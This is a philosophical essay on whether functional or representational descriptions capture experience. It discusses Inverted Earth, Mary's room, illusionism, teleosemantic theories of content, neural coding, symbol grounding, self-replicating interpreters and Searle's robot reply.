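The change is hard to imagine. If the sky turned from blue to yellow suddenly, you would notice. If it turned gradually, it might have to look green for a while. Externalists reply that a belief about blue must also become a belief about yellow somehow, and nobody supposes it is about green in between. Block adds that you could recall the sky on earlier birthdays and find that it had always looked the same. Lycan and Tye answer that the contents of your memories have changed too, so that when you say the sky looks as blue as ever, you now mean yellow, and your memory of a yellow-looking sky at home is false.

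This is logically consistent, but it fits badly with the argument from transparency, which relied on what Eloise could find by attending to her experience. If the sky could come to look yellow to her without her being able to tell, introspection is a poor guide to phenomenal character.

Externalists also have to account for evidence about how colours resemble one another. Adam Pautz points out that blue looks more like purple than like green, although blue surfaces reflect light more like green surfaces than purple ones. The resemblances people experience match their brain activity better than they match the surfaces. An externalist can say that vision misrepresents how similar the surfaces are, but then the natural place to look for the source of the mistake is inside the visual system.

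Representationalists can avoid these problems by identifying character with content that depends only on what is inside the person. Such content would stay the same throughout your time on Inverted Earth, so a description of you alone might determine it. But a functional description might still not be enough. Chalmers accepts content of this kind but denies that the phenomenal way of representing it reduces to a functional role. Papineau, in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, moves further from representationalism by arguing that sensory experiences are intrinsic states of people, with no essential relation to anything beyond them.

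Block also intended Inverted Earth to count against functionalism, because yellow things now normally cause a state that blue things used to cause. This changes the state's functional role if the inputs are coloured objects. But it is no objection to a functionalism whose inputs are signals in the optic nerve, because the functional description then stays the same and, on Block's own account, so does the way the sky looks.

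### What Mary learns

Many philosophers, including Brian Loar and William Lycan, reply to Jackson that when Mary first sees red, she gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. If they are right, the way red looks to her is a property she had already studied under its functional or physical name. We can then accept that red looks a certain way to her and still deny that there is any further quality for a description to miss.

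Similarly, a woman reading a company's accounts might discover that a certain employee is underpaid without realising that she is that employee. More figures might not help, because she already has the facts about the salary but lacks the thought "that's me".

The philosophers Katalin Balog and David Papineau suggest that Mary's new concept partly consists of the experience it refers to, much as a quotation contains the words it quotes. Mary couldn't form such a concept in her black-and-white room because she had never experienced red, and no textbook could have given her that experience. Thomas Clark (2005), in *Killing the Observer*, similarly says that she gains a new, non-conceptual way of representing something she already understood as a scientist. He adds that Jackson himself later abandoned the argument and became a representationalist.

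This explains why a description might fail to convey what red is like, but it doesn't show that a functional description determines what red is like. Suppose Mary's library has two floors, with books on the functional organisation of vision upstairs and books on its chemistry downstairs, and she has read them all. When she sees red, she acquires a concept of some property. A functionalist will say she had already read about that property upstairs, while someone who thinks experience depends on living matter can say she had read about it downstairs. Both can explain her surprise equally well, because the explanation depends on what kind of concept she has acquired and not on which property it picks out. Jackson's original view, that the books on neither floor described the property, also predicts her surprise.

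We have a further reason to accept that water is H₂O, because we can work out from how H₂O molecules behave why large numbers of them form a liquid that fills lakes and puts out fires. Joseph Levine argued that however much we know about the organisation or chemistry of vision, we can't work out from it why red looks the way it does. He called this the explanatory gap. People who identify experience with organisation often reply that identities don't need explaining. Nobody who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens asks why he was. But we need evidence that two names refer to one thing before we can stop asking, and the evidence that links experience with organisation also links it with living tissue.

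Chalmers argues against every version of the two-concept reply using zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to people but with no experience. If we can conceive of creatures physically identical to us who lack the special concepts that Mary acquires, then the physical facts don't explain why we have these concepts, and the gap is now between the physical facts and the concepts. If we can't, then a zombie would have the concepts too. But a zombie leaving Mary's room would not learn what red is like, so the concepts can't explain what Mary learns.

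Balog accepts that the explanation of the concepts has a gap and says we should expect one. If a concept contains an experience, thinking about the concept by way of that experience will produce the same puzzle that the experience did. This answer shows how the identity could hold despite the gap. It would not persuade someone who already doubted the identity, and it gives no reason to favor either of Mary's two floors.

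### Could the hurt be an illusion?

If you stare at a picture of an American flag with green stripes and then look at a white wall, you will seem to see red stripes. Daniel Dennett says there is no red stripe on the wall or in your mind, only a brain state that leads you to judge that you are seeing one. Representationalists can agree with that. Illusionists such as Dennett and Keith Frankish make a similar claim about the felt quality of the experience. They say it doesn't exist, and that we need to explain why people believe it does.

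A burn on the hand sets off many reactions: you snatch your hand away, your attention goes to it, your heart races and you become afraid of the stove. Frankish has recently proposed, as Clark describes in *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*, that the brain makes a highly simplified model of such reactions and that only this model is available to the rest of your thinking. You can compare the pain with other pains and say how bad it is, but you can't say what it consists of, because the model has no structure you can inspect. You therefore conclude that the pain has a pure, indescribable feel.

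If this is right, a functional description leaves nothing out. It can include the reactions, the simplified model and the belief that the model produces, and there is no further feel to describe. Any system with the same organisation would be just as sure that it had indescribable feelings.

The natural response is that an illusion of pain would hurt. A straight stick half under water can seem bent without being bent, but if your hand seems to hurt, it hurts. Clark (2019), in *Locating Consciousness*, makes the same objection about qualities in general. He argues that if something in experience appears to be qualitative, the appearance is itself qualitative, and we still have to explain it.

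Illusionists reply that "seems" has two meanings, as Block had said of "looks". It can describe how something feels, or only what a person is inclined to judge. A sum can seem wrong to an accountant without any feeling of wrongness. They say that pain seems to have an indescribable quality only in the sense that we are inclined to judge that it does. They accept that people are in pain, if that means being in a state that distresses them, holds their attention and makes them desperate for it to stop.

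The objector can't refute this by insisting that pain feels like something, because illusionists predict that people will insist on it. But illusionism is hard to accept. We ordinarily think that we judge a burn to hurt because it hurts, whereas illusionists say we would make the same judgement even though nothing hurts in the sense the objector has in mind. François Kammerer, who is sympathetic to illusionism, argues that no account so far explains why the illusion is so strong. We can accept that two lines in a drawing are the same length while they still look unequal, but it is much harder to accept that a toothache has no painful feel while we are having it.

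Clark also asks what form the mistaken belief takes. When you think that unicorns have horns, you may hear the words in your head or picture a horse with a horn, so the thought comes to you in sounds or colours. If those sounds and colours are also only judgements, it is hard to say what form those judgements take. An illusionist can answer that they are patterns of activity in neurons and don't have to appear to anybody. Clark himself had argued in 2005 that representations in the brain can guide what we do without anyone there to witness them.

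### Why qualities seem simple

Clark thinks experiences really do have qualities, so he is not an illusionist. But he denies that these qualities are private facts that each of us observes. He thinks they seem intrinsic because the brain uses its basic sensory representations to represent the world and does not represent the representations themselves.

A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose that the visual system codes each colour as three numbers. The sky is (2, 5, 9), a swimming pool is (3, 5, 8) and a tomato is (9, 2, 1). We can measure how different two colours are by the distance between them:

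sky and pool: √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.4

sky and tomato: √(7² + 3² + 8²) ≈ 11.0

Suppose that the parts of the brain responsible for thought and speech receive a label for each colour and the distances between colours, but not the three numbers. The person can then say that the sky is the same colour as before, and that it is more like the pool than the tomato, but not what its colour consists of. Blue is in fact a position in a space of colours, but it will seem to her to be simply blue, with no parts and no essential relation to other colours, and she will find it easy to imagine some other quality in its place. Clark points out that we have no practical need to know the numbers. To get around, we need information about the sky and the pool, not about how the brain encodes that information.

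The explanation weakens one common argument for non-relational qualities. If red would seem non-relational whether or not it was a position among other colours, then how it seems is not good evidence that it is non-relational.

The explanation doesn't show that there are no such qualities. A digital camera also codes colours as numbers and has no record of how it does so, but hardly anyone thinks that blue looks like anything to a camera. Clark would answer that a representation contributes to experience only when it is part of a unified model of oneself in a world and that model guides flexible behaviour. He tells readers who still feel that something specific has been left out, but can't say what, that his account predicts this feeling. It does, but someone who believed in a further, indescribable quality would make the same prediction.

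In 2005 Clark took consciousness to be a property of certain brain processes, but in *Locating Consciousness* he now rejects the view that experiences are brain states, because in principle anyone can observe a person's brain states but only she has her pain. He says that an experience is a kind of content, and that we don't find contents among the physical things that carry them, just as we can count cats without finding numbers among the cats.

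If experience is content, explaining experience requires explaining what gives a state its content. The same is true if the qualities of experience are an illusion, because a brain can't misrepresent itself as having indescribable feelings unless it can represent things. Lerchner says that physical states become symbols only for an agent who already has experiences. If that were true of all representation, an illusion of experience would require a real experience, and explaining experience as a kind of representation would be circular.

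## Whether representation always needs an interpreter

The claim that every representation needs an interpreter seems to lead to an endless regress. John Locke compared the mind to a dark room in which light from a small hole casts pictures of the outside world on a wall. A picture of an apple could help someone plan to fetch the apple, but only if they look at it and recognize it as a picture of an apple. If they do that using another picture inside their head, someone has to look at that picture too.

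We can set out the problem as an argument:

1. A state represents something only if something interprets it.
2. To interpret a state is to have a further state that represents what the first one stands for.
3. So every representation depends on a further representation.
4. A chain of representations, each depending on the next, can't go on for ever.
5. So if anything represents at all, then either some representation needs no interpreter, or interpreting doesn't always take a further representation.

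One reason to accept premise 4 is that a brain is finite. An endless chain wouldn't help anyway, because each state would get its content from the next and none would have any of its own. The word "further" in premise 2 excludes a state that interprets itself.

### Replacing the reader with a user

Fred Dretske's theory of content starts from natural signs. The rings in a tree trunk indicate the tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. Natural signs can't be false, since smoke from a theatre machine doesn't indicate a fire at all. To explain how representations can be false, Dretske added the idea of a function. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so it misrepresents the level if it sticks at "full" when the tank is empty. An engineer gave the gauge its function, but Dretske argued that evolution or learning can give one to a state in an animal.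 On his account, a state acquires the function of indicating something if it comes to control a movement because it indicates that thing.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving protects them only if there is danger nearby, so the slap means danger. It would mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, because its meaning depends on the cases in which diving protected beavers, and those cases explain why they still dive.

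The beavers that dive might have thoughts about danger, but Millikan's account also applies to parts of a single brain, which need no such thoughts. Cells in a frog's eye produce a signal, and the circuits that control the frog's tongue consume it. These circuits only have to send the tongue to the right place at the right time; they don't have to represent what the signal stands for. Millikan therefore keeps something in the interpreter's role but denies that it needs a further representation, so the regress ends when the circuits move the tongue.

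Both theories use "function" to mean a purpose, so Dretske and Millikan, unlike functionalists about causal roles, have to answer Searle's claim that purposes depend on what people value. They can answer that even if people came to value the heart's thumping above everything else, the reason animals with hearts survived would be the same. A defender can also accept that in Searle's example of colds, making people sneeze has a function for the virus, which is to spread it, whether or not people approve.

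### The frog and the pellet

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that some cells in a frog's retina respond strongly to small dark objects moving across its view. A frog will snap at a passing fly, but also at a passing lead pellet. Whether the pellet has fooled the frog depends on what the signal from these cells represents.

| What passes the frog | If the signal means "small dark thing" | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" |
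|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| An edible beetle | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
| A poisonous fly | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |

Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's brain represents flies or small dark things. If nearly all the small dark things in the frogs' ancestral pond were edible flies, frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at small dark things would have eaten about the same food and left about the same number of offspring.

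If the flies in the frog's pond had contained no nourishment, snapping at them would have wasted energy, and evolution would not have connected the signal to the tongue. If the pond had held edible beetles instead of flies, evolution would still have made the connection. So the explanation of why frogs have this signal mentions food but doesn't need to mention flies. It also mentions being small and dark, because otherwise the cells would not have responded. Millikan takes the content to be food, since that is what the frog's tongue and stomach need. Karen Neander takes it to be a small, dark, moving thing, since the retina's own contribution is to respond to such things. Food explains why the signal helped and the small, dark, moving thing explains why it occurred, but the idea of a function doesn't determine which of the two is the content.

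Millikan's answer also risks including too much. The physicist Jochen Szangolies gives an example in the comments on Conscious Entities' *Jochen's intentional automata* (2016), a blog post about his work. To make applesauce, you need a working stove as well as an apple, but your thought of an apple is not about the stove. Theories that define content by its causes have trouble too, because an oddly shaped pear might make you think of an apple. Szangolies suggests counting only what both causes the thought and is needed for the applesauce. That rules out the stove, which doesn't cause the thought, and the pear, which won't make applesauce, and leaves the apple.

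For the frog, the two lists overlap at small, dark, edible things. That is a sensible answer, and on it the pellet counts as a mistake. But the cook intends to make applesauce, and an intention already has content. To avoid explaining content by more content, we have to make the goal a biological function, as Millikan did.

### What neuroscientists count as representation

Neuroscientists have a practical version of the frog problem whenever they claim that some brain activity represents a face or a direction of motion. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, a review that a journal published in 2026, sort the evidence for such claims under four headings. Suppose that r is a neural response and s is the feature it might represent. Two of the headings have simple formulas:

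sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Here H measures uncertainty, and I(s; r) measures how much learning r reduces our uncertainty about s, or learning s reduces our uncertainty about r. Sensitivity is high if we can work out the feature from the response. Specificity is high if most of the variation in the response comes from the feature rather than from noise or something else. A response to faces shows invariance if, for a given face, it stays the same when the lighting or position changes. A response is functional if the rest of the brain uses the information it carries.

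A simplified frog shows what we can and can't determine from these measures. The frog has a cell that fires at dark objects but not at pale ones. In the pond, it meets dark flies and pale petals equally often. In the laboratory, it meets dark flies, dark pellets, pale edible grubs and pale scraps of paper, all equally often.

| | Sensitivity in the pond | Sensitivity in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
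| To whether the object is dark | 1 | 1 |
| To whether the object is food | 1 | 0 |

In the laboratory, half of the dark objects and half of the pale ones are food, so the cell's firing carries no information about food. In the pond, being dark and being food always go together. We can't measure how much the firing reduces our uncertainty about food there once we know whether the object is dark, because no uncertainty remains and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Pohl and colleagues make a similar point about apples. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness, so the experimenter should use a variety that can be ripe while green.

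Laboratory experiments therefore show what the cell responds to but not what its signal is for, because the signal acquired its function in the pond, where there were no pellets.

The condition about use helps more with the regress. With a sophisticated enough model, researchers can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in the earliest visual areas of the brain. This shows that researchers can read the activity, but not that the brain uses the same information. To show that it does, they have to intervene. Pohl and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which Daniel Salzman and others stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and monkeys became more likely to report motion in that direction. The monkeys' brains were using those signals whether or not any scientist interpreted them.

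Pohl and colleagues intend their headings to organise evidence, not to define representation, and they cite a survey in which neuroscientists were very unsure what counts as evidence for representation. They also set aside imagination and the representation of goals, which don't depend on how the world is. A theory of content has to cover these too, since people can think about Pegasus.

### From use to experience

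Dretske's and Millikan's accounts of content do not mention experience, so using them to explain experience is not circular. *Content* does this, in the hope that a mature science of representation will show why systems like us must have experiences. But the frog's two candidate contents point to a problem for this approach. Ripe tomatoes are red, and noticing their colour presumably helped our ancestors because ripe fruit is better to eat. If what it is like to see a tomato consists in what the visual state represents, and function does not settle whether that is redness or ripeness, then function does not settle how the tomato looks either. Yet the tomato looks definitely red. Neander's choice would give the right result, but we would need an independent reason for making it.

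Dretske's account faces a different problem because it makes a state's function depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact replica of him. This Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Dretske's account none of his states has a function. His states therefore represent nothing, and if experience is representation, he feels nothing when he burns his hand. Dretske accepted this conclusion. If he is right, a functional description has to include a system's history to determine what its experiences are like, as it does on the externalist view of Inverted Earth.

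### Dennett's denial

Dennett thinks there may be no fact about whether the frog's signal means "food" or "small dark thing", and that human thoughts are in the same position. He describes a drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. Its owner ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight. On its first day there, nothing inside the machine has changed, so whether it is mistaking balboas for quarters or correctly detecting balboas depends on what people now want it for. Most of us accept this about a drinks machine, and Dennett asks why we should expect a deeper answer about ourselves.

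Dennett imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you hibernate in a capsule and build a robot to look after it. For four hundred years, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. It will make plans you never thought of, but its goals come from yours, so its representations are derived from yours if any machine's are derived from its maker's. Dennett then borrows Richard Dawkins's idea that our genes built us to protect them, much as you built the robot to protect you. He argues that if the robot's representations are derived from yours, then yours are derived from natural selection.

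This comparison is imperfect because the robot's states can borrow their content from your thoughts, but natural selection has no thoughts to borrow from and doesn't interpret anything. Human thoughts therefore count as original representation even on Dennett's own account. He instead denies that our thoughts have more definite content than their functions give them. He and Millikan can agree about how the regress ends and disagree about what to say when a thought's function doesn't settle its content.

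Another part of Dennett's view seems to bring the interpreter back. He says we attribute beliefs by taking "the intentional stance", which means treating a thing as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting what it will do. But taking a stance towards something involves having beliefs about it. If having beliefs required somebody else to take a stance towards us, the regress would start again. Dennett can answer that the patterns that make these predictions succeed exist whether or not anyone makes the predictions. He compares the self to a centre of gravity, and a chair tips over at the same angle even if nobody has calculated its centre of gravity. On this reading, a system represents something if an interpretation of it would work, and there doesn't have to be an interpreter.

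According to Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Frances Egan holds a related view. She is a realist about the physical states that serve as computational vehicles of representation, but an anti-realist about what they represent. Shagrir suspects that the two are harder to separate than she thinks. Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, argues that representation makes theories of computation observer-relative, and that anyone who wants an objective theory should define computation without it. Giving up objective content would be a serious loss for those who explain experience as content, though it would not affect functionalism about causal roles.

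Illusionists might seem to face this problem too, because they say that the brain misrepresents its own states. If there is no fact about whether the frog is wrong about food or right about a small dark thing, there may also be no fact about whether a person's brain is wrong about an indescribable feel or right about some reaction in the body. Dennett could reply that content can be imprecise without being completely undetermined, since nobody thinks the frog's signal means "large white thing". But illusionists need content precise enough to establish that there is a mistake, and the frog example shows that functions don't always make it that precise.

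### Consciousness as the source of content

Searle starts from the conviction that our thoughts have definite contents. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O. Searle argues that only the way things seem to the man, and nothing about his neurons or behaviour, distinguishes these two desires. While the man is asleep, he still believes that Paris is in France, but the belief then exists only as a state of his neurons. Searle infers that this state is a belief about Paris because it can cause a conscious thought about Paris. His general claim, the connection principle, is that a state has original content only if it is conscious or could, in principle, become conscious.

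The argument's premise that the two desires are functionally the same is doubtful, because the man would reach for a bottle labelled "water" but not for one labelled "H₂O". Searle would reply that such differences always fit more than one account of what the man wants. Another objection to the principle is that it denies original content to the early stages of vision and to any rules of grammar that nobody could bring to mind. Pohl and colleagues' four headings don't mention consciousness, so Searle has to say that when neuroscientists say these cases involve representation, they mean only that one part of the brain carries information that another part uses.

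In the early 2000s Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Brian Loar developed the idea that experience has content by itself, which philosophers now call phenomenal intentionality. Suppose a brain came together by chance in a vat and has exactly the experiences of someone looking at a tomato. It seems to this brain that there is a red, round thing in front of it, so on their view it represents one, although no tomato has ever affected it and none of its states has a history of use. Swampman would also see red from his first moment. Defenders add that experience seems to have a definiteness that functions lack, because the tomato looks red, not "red or ripe".

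If this is right, conscious states don't need an interpreter to represent something, though all other representations still could. Uriah Kriegel, for example, has proposed that an unconscious state has content only in the sense that an ideal interpreter would assign content to it.

Thought is a harder case for the view than vision. Descartes pointed out that we can think about a figure with a thousand sides but can't picture it clearly. Thinking about a figure with 1,001 sides feels much the same, although the two thoughts are about different things. Some defenders reply that thinking has a distinctive feel of its own, apart from any pictures or words, but many people can't find it when they look for it. The view must also explain why the look of red presents a surface as red rather than merely accompanying it. Saying that experience has content by its nature stops the regress but doesn't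 explain how anything comes to be about anything.

The consequences for explaining experience depend on the order in which we put things. Dretske's order is

function → content → experience

If content comes from experience instead, then anyone who also explains experience by content is going in a circle:

experience → content → experience

A philosopher can avoid the circle by saying that an experience's character and its content are the same thing, so neither produces the other. This position is consistent, and it is close to Chalmers's view that experience represents in a way that no functional role captures. But a philosopher who takes it gives up on explaining experience in terms of something else.

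Phenomenal intentionality does not, however, threaten every view on which organisation determines experience. Chalmers can accept the order

organisation → experience → content

because the organisation he has in mind consists of causes and effects, which don't have to represent anything.

### Can a state interpret itself?

In 2015, Szangolies proposed that some states interpret themselves, so that interpreting a state doesn't always require a further state. This seems to start another regress, because a state that represented itself completely would also have to represent that it represents itself, and so on.

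He points out that the theory of reproduction once had the same difficulty. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete plan of itself. The plan is part of the machine, so it would have to include a plan of the plan. Some early biologists thought that every organism began as a tiny version of itself inside a parent, with even tinier offspring already inside it.

John von Neumann found a way round this around 1950. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes his design in terms of a constructor A, a copier B, a controller C and a tape φ(X), which holds a coded description of some machine X. The constructor reads the tape and builds X from spare parts. The copier duplicates the tape without reading it. The controller makes them work in turn, so that together they add a new machine and a new tape to the world:

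A + B + C + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

Now let X be the machine A + B + C:

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

The right-hand side is a complete copy of the left. The tape describes the machine but not the tape itself. The offspring gets its own tape because the copier duplicates the parent's tape as an object, while the constructor follows it as instructions.

Szangolies combines this design with the idea that a symbol's meaning lies in the action it causes. If one pattern causes a second to build a third, then the third is what the first means to the second. A self-copying pattern causes itself to build something, so it means something to itself. Suppose an animal's brain contains such a pattern, and seeing an apple alters the pattern's tape. The altered pattern builds a different successor, which makes the animal reach out. Reaching succeeds only if an apple is there, so the pattern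 is about the apple, and no further reader is involved.

He thinks theories like Millikan's leave out whom a representation has meaning for. When Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell, the response is appropriate to food, so we can say that the bell stands for food. But all the dog knows, he says, is that it has started to salivate. The bell has a meaning for Pavlov, who is studying the dog, but not for the dog. A pattern that reads itself is supposed to fill this gap, because its meaning would be for the pattern itself.

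Von Neumann's design ends the regress of plans, but it is less clear that it ends the regress of interpreters. When the constructor reads the tape, each part of the tape causes it to put some part in place. If that is enough for interpretation, then the circuits that control the frog's tongue also interpret the signal from its eye, and interpretation doesn't require self-copying. If it is not enough, it is hard to see why it would become enough when the thing built resembles the builder. A bacterium copies itself using a coded description that it both reads and duplicates, but few people would say that the bacterium therefore means something to itself.

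A reader of the blog asked Szangolies whether water that shifts a rock has a meaning for the rock. He answered that the rock merely reacts, because nothing counts as success or failure for it. That seems right, but it means his account relies on a standard of success, which copying doesn't provide, though a biological function would.

Peter Hankins, who writes Conscious Entities, calls the proposal "a novel and very promising solution to the regress", but thinks it leaves open which of many possible meanings a symbol has. Szangolies agreed, and also admitted that he had not yet explained what distinguishes believing there is an apple from wanting one, or how seeing, smelling and remembering an apple can all be about the same apple.

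In later work he makes the self-copying pattern reason about what to do. It acts only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. Building a successor is an action too, so before it builds one, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way:

if a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ", it can prove φ

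A system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, or those of a successor with the same axioms. It can prove this only for a successor with weaker axioms. Its own predecessor must then have had stronger axioms, and the system before that stronger ones still, so the regress returns.

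Szangolies replies that the pattern can be reliable without proof that it is, just as a car can be red without proof. He argues that what is true of the pattern depends on its non-relational properties, which he identifies with the qualities of experience. This makes experience the source of content, an option that Hankins says the 2015 paper had rejected. But the car example doesn't require the properties to be non-relational. The signal from a frog's eye is for catching food, with no proof needed, because of relations among the signal, the tongue and the meals of earlier frogs.

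## Whether a system can contain the dictionary for its own symbols

A frog has no list in its head that pairs signals from its eye with things in the pond, and on Millikan's account it doesn't need one. Engineers do write such lists for the machines they build, and it can seem that a machine would know what its own states meant if it had a copy of its list.

Suppose a small device has a memory cell that holds four binary digits, and its manual says that 0110 means "red". We copy the manual into the device. What we store is neither a colour nor a word as an English speaker knows it, but a code for three letters:

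0110 → 01110010 01100101 01100100

Anyone who knows English and the usual computer code for letters can read the right-hand side as "red". The device has only a short string of digits paired with a longer one. We could also store the letter code, and then a whole English dictionary, but each would only add more strings. Another engineer might use a code in which the same 24 digits spell "hot", and read 0110 as a temperature warning. The device would go through the same states under either reading.

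The stored table does affect what the device does. For instance, the device could send the longer string to a printer whenever the cell holds 0110. But it would do this even if 0110 had never had anything to do with colour. If we connect the cell to a light sensor, so that it switches to 0110 when red light arrives, the cell is linked to red things whether or not the memory contains a table. The dictionary problem therefore shows that an internal table can't give a system's states their content, but not that those states have no content.

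### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language would find this very difficult but might manage it, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of a first language and their knowledge of the world. Someone with no first language would go from one meaningless shape to another forever. Harnad thinks a mind that only manipulated symbols would be in the same position. He asks how its symbols could have meanings that don't depend on the meanings in our heads, and calls this the symbol grounding problem.

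A learner would need outside help with only some words. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues, 2014) examines how many words someone has to learn in some other way before they can learn the rest from definitions. A tiny dictionary shows the method, if we ignore grammatical words such as "not".

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| big | not small |
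| small | not big |
| animal | something alive |
| alive | like an animal |
| horse | a big animal |
| foal | a small horse |

No definition uses "foal", so we can set it aside. None of the remaining definitions uses "horse", so we can set that aside too. That leaves four words, which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues would call the kernel. They form two circles, "big" with "small" and "animal" with "alive", and a learner has to know one word from each. Someone who knows "big" and "alive" can work out "small" and "animal", then "horse", then "foal". Any other choice of one word from each circle also works, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 smallest sets of two words each.

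Any dictionary that defines all its words contains at least one circle of definitions. If we start with a word, look up a word in its definition, and keep going, we must eventually return to a word we have already looked up, because the dictionary is finite. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues measured how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions alone in four dictionaries.

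| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

The smallest set found in each dictionary contains between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent of its words. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing produced sets that may be slightly larger than the true minimum. Each dictionary also has a huge number of different minimum-size sets, so no single set of a few hundred words is the foundation of English.

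These figures are approximate because the analysis used only the most common meaning of each word for each part of speech and treated a definition as an unordered collection of words. A person who knew 373 words of English would struggle to learn the rest from a dictionary, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues claim only that it would be possible in principle. But the results show that definitions can supply the meanings of nearly all words once something else has given a small number of words their meanings.

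Harnad's proposal for that small number starts with the senses. To tell two horses apart, a person needs something like a copy of the pattern that each casts on the retina. To recognise both as horses, she needs a detector for features that horses have and mules don't. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn to detect such features by trying out names and being corrected. If it also learns to recognise stripes, "zebra" can be defined as "horse with stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could pick one out.

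Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that Harnad's proposal only connects words to sensory representations, and that we still need to know how those come to represent anything. Harnad partly answers this by saying that the link from horses to the detector is simply causal. But he also says that a sensory copy doesn't mean a horse any more than a camera's image does. The teacher's correction is the more useful part of his proposal. If a learner says "horse" in front of a mule and the teacher corrects her, her response was wrong by a standard that concerns horses, and a camera's image can't be wrong in that way. This is close to Dretske's idea that learning gives a state the function of indicating something.

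A sceptic might say that a system can't start this process unless it already has meaningful states. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, presents this difficulty as a dilemma for anyone who thinks the mind is a digital computer. Either the mind computes with meaningful symbols, and so had meaning from the start, or it computes with meaningless ones, and no process in it is about anything yet. Müller argues that only a process that is about something could give symbols their meaning. That step is doubtful because, although a child needs a teacher who knows what horses are, function-based theories of content hold that natural selection can give states their meaning without itself being about anything.

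### Who holds the key to a neural code?

Neuroscientists write a kind of dictionary for the brain when they show an animal bars at different angles, count how often a cell fires, and say that the cell encodes the angle. The neuroscientist Romain Brette objected to this way of speaking in *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019). He argued first that the correspondence between firing and angle depends on details of the experiment that the firing doesn't convey. An invented cell, with its number of spikes for each kind of bar, illustrates this.

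| | Bright bar | Dim bar |
|---|---|---|
| **Upright** | 20 | 10 |
| **Tilted** | 10 | 5 |

Ten spikes from a neuron mean that a bar is tilted if every bar in the experiment is bright, and upright if every bar is dim. The experimenter knows whether the bars are bright or dim, but the next cell in the brain receives only the ten spikes.

A second cell can remove this ambiguity. If it responds more to tilted bars, with the two rows of the table swapped, then an upright bar always makes the first cell fire twice as often as the second, and a tilted bar makes it fire half as often. The pair therefore carries information about the angle at any brightness. But bars also differ in length, colour and speed, which experimenters often keep constant, so a table that works in the laboratory may fail outside it.

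Brette's second argument would apply even to an unambiguous code. A code informs only someone who already knows what its entries refer to. The experimenter knows what an upright bar is, because she put it on the screen. A perceptual system doesn't start with that knowledge, and Brette argued that the system has to build it from the relations between its sensory signals and the animal's actions.

The journal published replies alongside the article. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle argued that Brette had misdescribed the causal claims involved, and that dividing a complicated system into stages and asking what each one encodes is a legitimate way to model it. Roberto Gulli agreed that people read causes into correlations, but thought neuroscientists would do better to improve how they infer causes than to argue about the word "coding". Brette responded that the metaphor treats the brain as a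 bureaucracy.

I think Brette is right that the experimenter has the table matching angles to spikes, and that we shouldn't assume the brain consults it. But a brain may not need such a table. The later stages of the brain in Salzman's monkeys could use signals about motion without one, as long as they responded in ways that suited what was happening in front of the monkey.

### Adding a camera and motors

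If what matters is the relation between signals and actions, we could put the computer in a robot. Critics of the Chinese room argument proposed this, and Searle called it the robot reply. They accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that a program alone in a room understands nothing, but they thought this was because it had no contact with the world outside it. If it had a camera to see apples and an arm to pick them up, they argued, its symbols would be about apples.

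Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. The camera's output reaches him as more Chinese characters, and some of the characters he hands back move the arm, though he doesn't know it. He still understands no Chinese. He added that the robot reply "tacitly concedes that cognition is not solely a matter of formal ..." (quoted in Bishop and Nasuto).

That concession matters to someone who thinks the right program is sufficient for a mind, wherever it runs. It matters little to other functionalists, who already included injury and wincing in their definition of pain. They can also reply that Searle's ignorance proves nothing about the robot. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) takes the lesson of the Chinese room to be that we must explain how a system can understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols doesn't. Searle thinks the whole system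 wouldn't understand Chinese either, even with cameras and microphones.

Searle's answer is about understanding, but a symbol might refer to something without anyone in the system understanding it. Suppose Searle receives a certain character only when an apple is in front of the robot's camera, and his reply makes the robot's arm close around the apple. If the robot keeps a rule only when the arm comes back with an apple, on theories like Dretske's the character can acquire the function of indicating apples. Searle doesn't need to know this, just as a nerve cell doesn't need to know what it is for.

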